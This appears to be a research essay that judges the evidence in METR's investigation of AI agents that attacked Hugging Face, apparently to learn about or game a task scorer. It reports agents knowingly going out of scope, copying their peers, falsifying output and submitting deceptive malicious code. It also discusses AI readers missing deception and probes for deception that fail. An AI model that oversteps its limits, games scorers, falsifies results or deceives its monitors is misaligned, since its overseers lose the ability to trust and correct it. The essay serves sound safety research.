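| Only 25 of 100 cited a direct assignment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two rows are better evidence against the explanation that the agents stole answers than the 60–30 split is, because they don't depend on an AI reader choosing between two motives that an agent expressed together. The third row doesn't help choose between the explanations.

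The last column is a problem for METR's conclusion because imitation fits all four rows as well as an interest in the scorer does. METR had a tag for helping other agents but none for imitating them, although one agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 per cent of the agents that were already exchanging messages joined in. An imitator might also adopt the group's stated aim, so even the 97 agents that mentioned the scorer are only modest evidence against imitation. If nobody had thought of imitation, the scorer explanation would have looked like the only one left.

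Heuer's method also loses information by counting marks. Suppose three clues are each 1.5 times as probable under explanation B as under A, and a fourth is 100 times as probable under A as under B. A has three marks against it and B has one, so an analyst who counts marks would prefer B. But if the clues are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 100/1.5³, or about 30 to 1 in favour of A.

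Experiments have given the method little support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation only among participants without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not, using a task for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100 per cent and then combining the judgements of several analysts reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

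Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 intelligence analysts working on a hypothesis-testing task, some of them trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The trained analysts did not follow all the method's steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed. This was a small, short exercise, so it is weak evidence about investigations that last weeks. It also measured the analysts' own judgement, not whether the method's table of explanations and evidence helps readers. The table may still help readers see which explanations the investigators considered and challenge individual entries.

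### Listing the reasons for doubt

A table of rivals leaves out other ways a case can fail, such as bad evidence. Safety engineers have a method that covers these too. They often have to write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed judging how much confidence such a case deserves by the doubts it eliminates. The method later became known as eliminative argumentation.

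*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt". The writer of a case tries to identify every source of doubt, which engineers call a defeater, and shows why each one can be dismissed. A defeater can be a reason that the claim might be false, that the evidence might be wrong, or that the claim might not follow even from good evidence.

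BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical equipment, asks its engineers to argue that a system is unsafe. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to find support for that view, so asking them to argue the opposite leads them to find objections. This is the company's own account of its practice, not a controlled comparison.

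Applied to METR's case, the claim is that the agents knowingly attacked Hugging Face, mainly to understand the scorer.

| Reason for doubt | Kind | Evidence against the doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They wanted solutions | Claim | They could already work out the strings | Weakened |
| They didn't know the attack was out of bounds | Claim | Agents often wrote that it was | Mostly removed |
| They were going along with other agents | Claim | Only 25 of 100 cited an assignment | Open |
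| The records were incomplete or false | Evidence | METR traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent | Mostly removed |
| The AI readers mislabelled the motives | Evidence | Little checking by people | Open |
| The agents' written reasoning misstated their motives | Evidence | No experiment on the agents | Open |
| Agents that joined at the peak differed from those that started the attack | Inference | Accounts of a few leading agents | Open |

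METR based the second answer on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, in which it found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task. On the third, an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they took requests as instructions. METR could not pursue this doubt because it had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

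The fourth doubt was more serious than in most investigations, because agents had falsified output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR judged that these falsifications were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones that it had missed.

The fifth doubt is also greater than usual. METR had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a misleading description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

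METR looked separately for signs that the agents were trying to deceive people and found only rare, weak ones. But an earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified output, so a scan that finds nothing is little evidence that there was no deception. METR could add a positive control by planting known examples of deception in some transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

The terms of access also matter. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR says that the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its claims. A commenter on the forum LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and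 called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

### Whether to count the doubts removed

*Measuring Assurance Case Confidence Using Baconian Probabilities* (Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein, 2013) expresses confidence in an eliminative argument as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. "Baconian" refers to Francis Bacon's idea of learning by elimination. If we count the mostly removed doubts as eliminated, METR's claim scores 2 out of 7. This score measures how much of the identified work is finished, and does not mean the claim has a two-sevenths probability of being true.

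The score depends on how the writer divides up the doubts. Splitting the doubt about records into missing messages, missing transcripts and falsified output would raise METR's score to 4 out of 9 without adding any evidence. The count also gives every doubt the same weight, although a mistake in the AI readers' labels would damage the conclusion far more than a few missing messages. It can penalise honesty too, because reporting a new doubt that the writer can't answer lowers the score. The count may be useful for tracking one team's progress on a fixed list, but it is a poor way to compare two reports.

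Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, start instead from a positive argument for the claim. They recommend that sceptical critics raise defeaters against it, because the people who assess such an argument are prone to confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same framework to arguments that an advanced AI system is safe. Evidence can refute a defeater, but if it sustains one, the developers have to change the argument or the system. Until they have dealt with the defeater, the claim it affects is unsupported, however many other defeaters they have answered, and so is every claim that depends on that one, up to the conclusion that the system is safe.

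Under this rule, METR's conclusion about motive is unsupported for now, although its account of what the agents did could still stand. As an exception, a team can accept a doubt as residual and complete the case anyway. Choosing which doubts to accept is therefore very important, particularly since *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expects teams to be short of time and recommends dealing with the most important doubts first.

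*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, listing the doubt's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it. It warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which can make a case look more thoroughly examined than it is. The records let a reader check whether the writers answered several easy doubts and dismissed a hard one.

### What a claim about motive requires

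Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose standards for research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They distinguish three kinds of evidence by what each lets researchers claim. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects across reasonable variations in the setting. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations. Researchers don't have to work through the three in order, but a claim about intent needs the third kind. Gupta and colleagues say readers should treat the claim as unsupported without it.

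In their checklist, they ask researchers to write down two to five other explanations of the behaviour, test them and report which remain plausible. They cite Arditi and colleagues' work on refusals as a good example of causal evidence. That work found a direction in models' activations that seemed to produce refusals. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests but barely changed their scores on general tests, so the intervention had not simply damaged them.

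Gupta and colleagues fault several published claims for alternatives that the original researchers had not tested well enough:

- They say the shutdown experiments by Palisade Research did not separate self-preservation from unclear instructions or a drive to finish the task. The DeepMind tests they cite in support did not include Grok 4.
- In studies of emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tune a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Gupta and colleagues argue that many of these studies don't adequately test whether any unusual training would weaken a model's safeguards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on harmless toilet-related text gave 4.52 per cent.
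- Some probes that are meant to detect deception react to its surface features. Gupta and colleagues tested two on honest material, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and a model playing a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs. The probes often labelled these as deceptive.

Their figures for emergent misalignment also depend on how the answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers while varying settings such as which model acted as judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. The rates of about 5 per cent after harmless training are therefore good evidence that researchers need such a control, but that figure is not a fixed amount to subtract from other studies' results.

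Critics could object that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, and that tobacco companies and others have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting. A company can act on METR's findings without settling why the agents behaved as they did, as long as nobody presents the motive as established.

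By these standards, METR's account of what the agents did is well supported, but its conclusion about their motive was not tested by an intervention. The main analyses METR describes all use existing records. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model, which METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so nobody could rerun the incident with one thing changed.

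If OpenAI restored the model, researchers could replay the incident against a simulated copy of the website. In one version, they would give the agents a full description of the scorer, including a real check on how they had obtained the string. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should then attack less often, while those that wanted solutions or were imitating others should continue. A second version would keep the technical information in the messages but remove every sign of how many agents had joined. Only imitators should then attack less often. The first version might also discourage all agents by convincing them that cheating was hopeless, so the researchers would need to check how the agents' reasoning changed.

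### Testing the report itself

Even when nobody can replay the incident, researchers can test the method behind the report. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests creating two models that take the same bad action, one for misaligned reasons and one by mistake. Investigators would write a report on each, and a third party would judge whether the reports incriminate only the first model. A method that produces equally damning reports on both can't show whether a model is misaligned. CHIVE's judging step also scores a written investigation, but without a known correct answer to compare it with.

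The post describes a simple version that used a simulated task in which a model has to repay a friend. The misaligned model had a hidden second task, to send money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. To create the innocent model, the researchers had a model repay the friend honestly, then replaced the correct address with the false one throughout its record. Both records then contained a payment to the same address, but the innocent model had only done what it was told. The researchers call this version "hacky", and editing a record may leave inconsistencies that make the innocent model easy to identify.

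Researchers could test METR's classification of motives in a similar way. They could instruct some agents to look for solutions and others to look for information about the scorer, delete those instructions from the transcripts, and have the same AI readers choose each agent's primary motive. If the readers labelled a third of the solution-seekers as interested in the scorer, and made no errors in the other direction, a 60–30 split towards interest in the scorer would really be 45–45. Agents that follow an instruction may explain themselves more clearly than agents that form a goal on their own, so the test would probably understate the readers' errors on the real transcripts.
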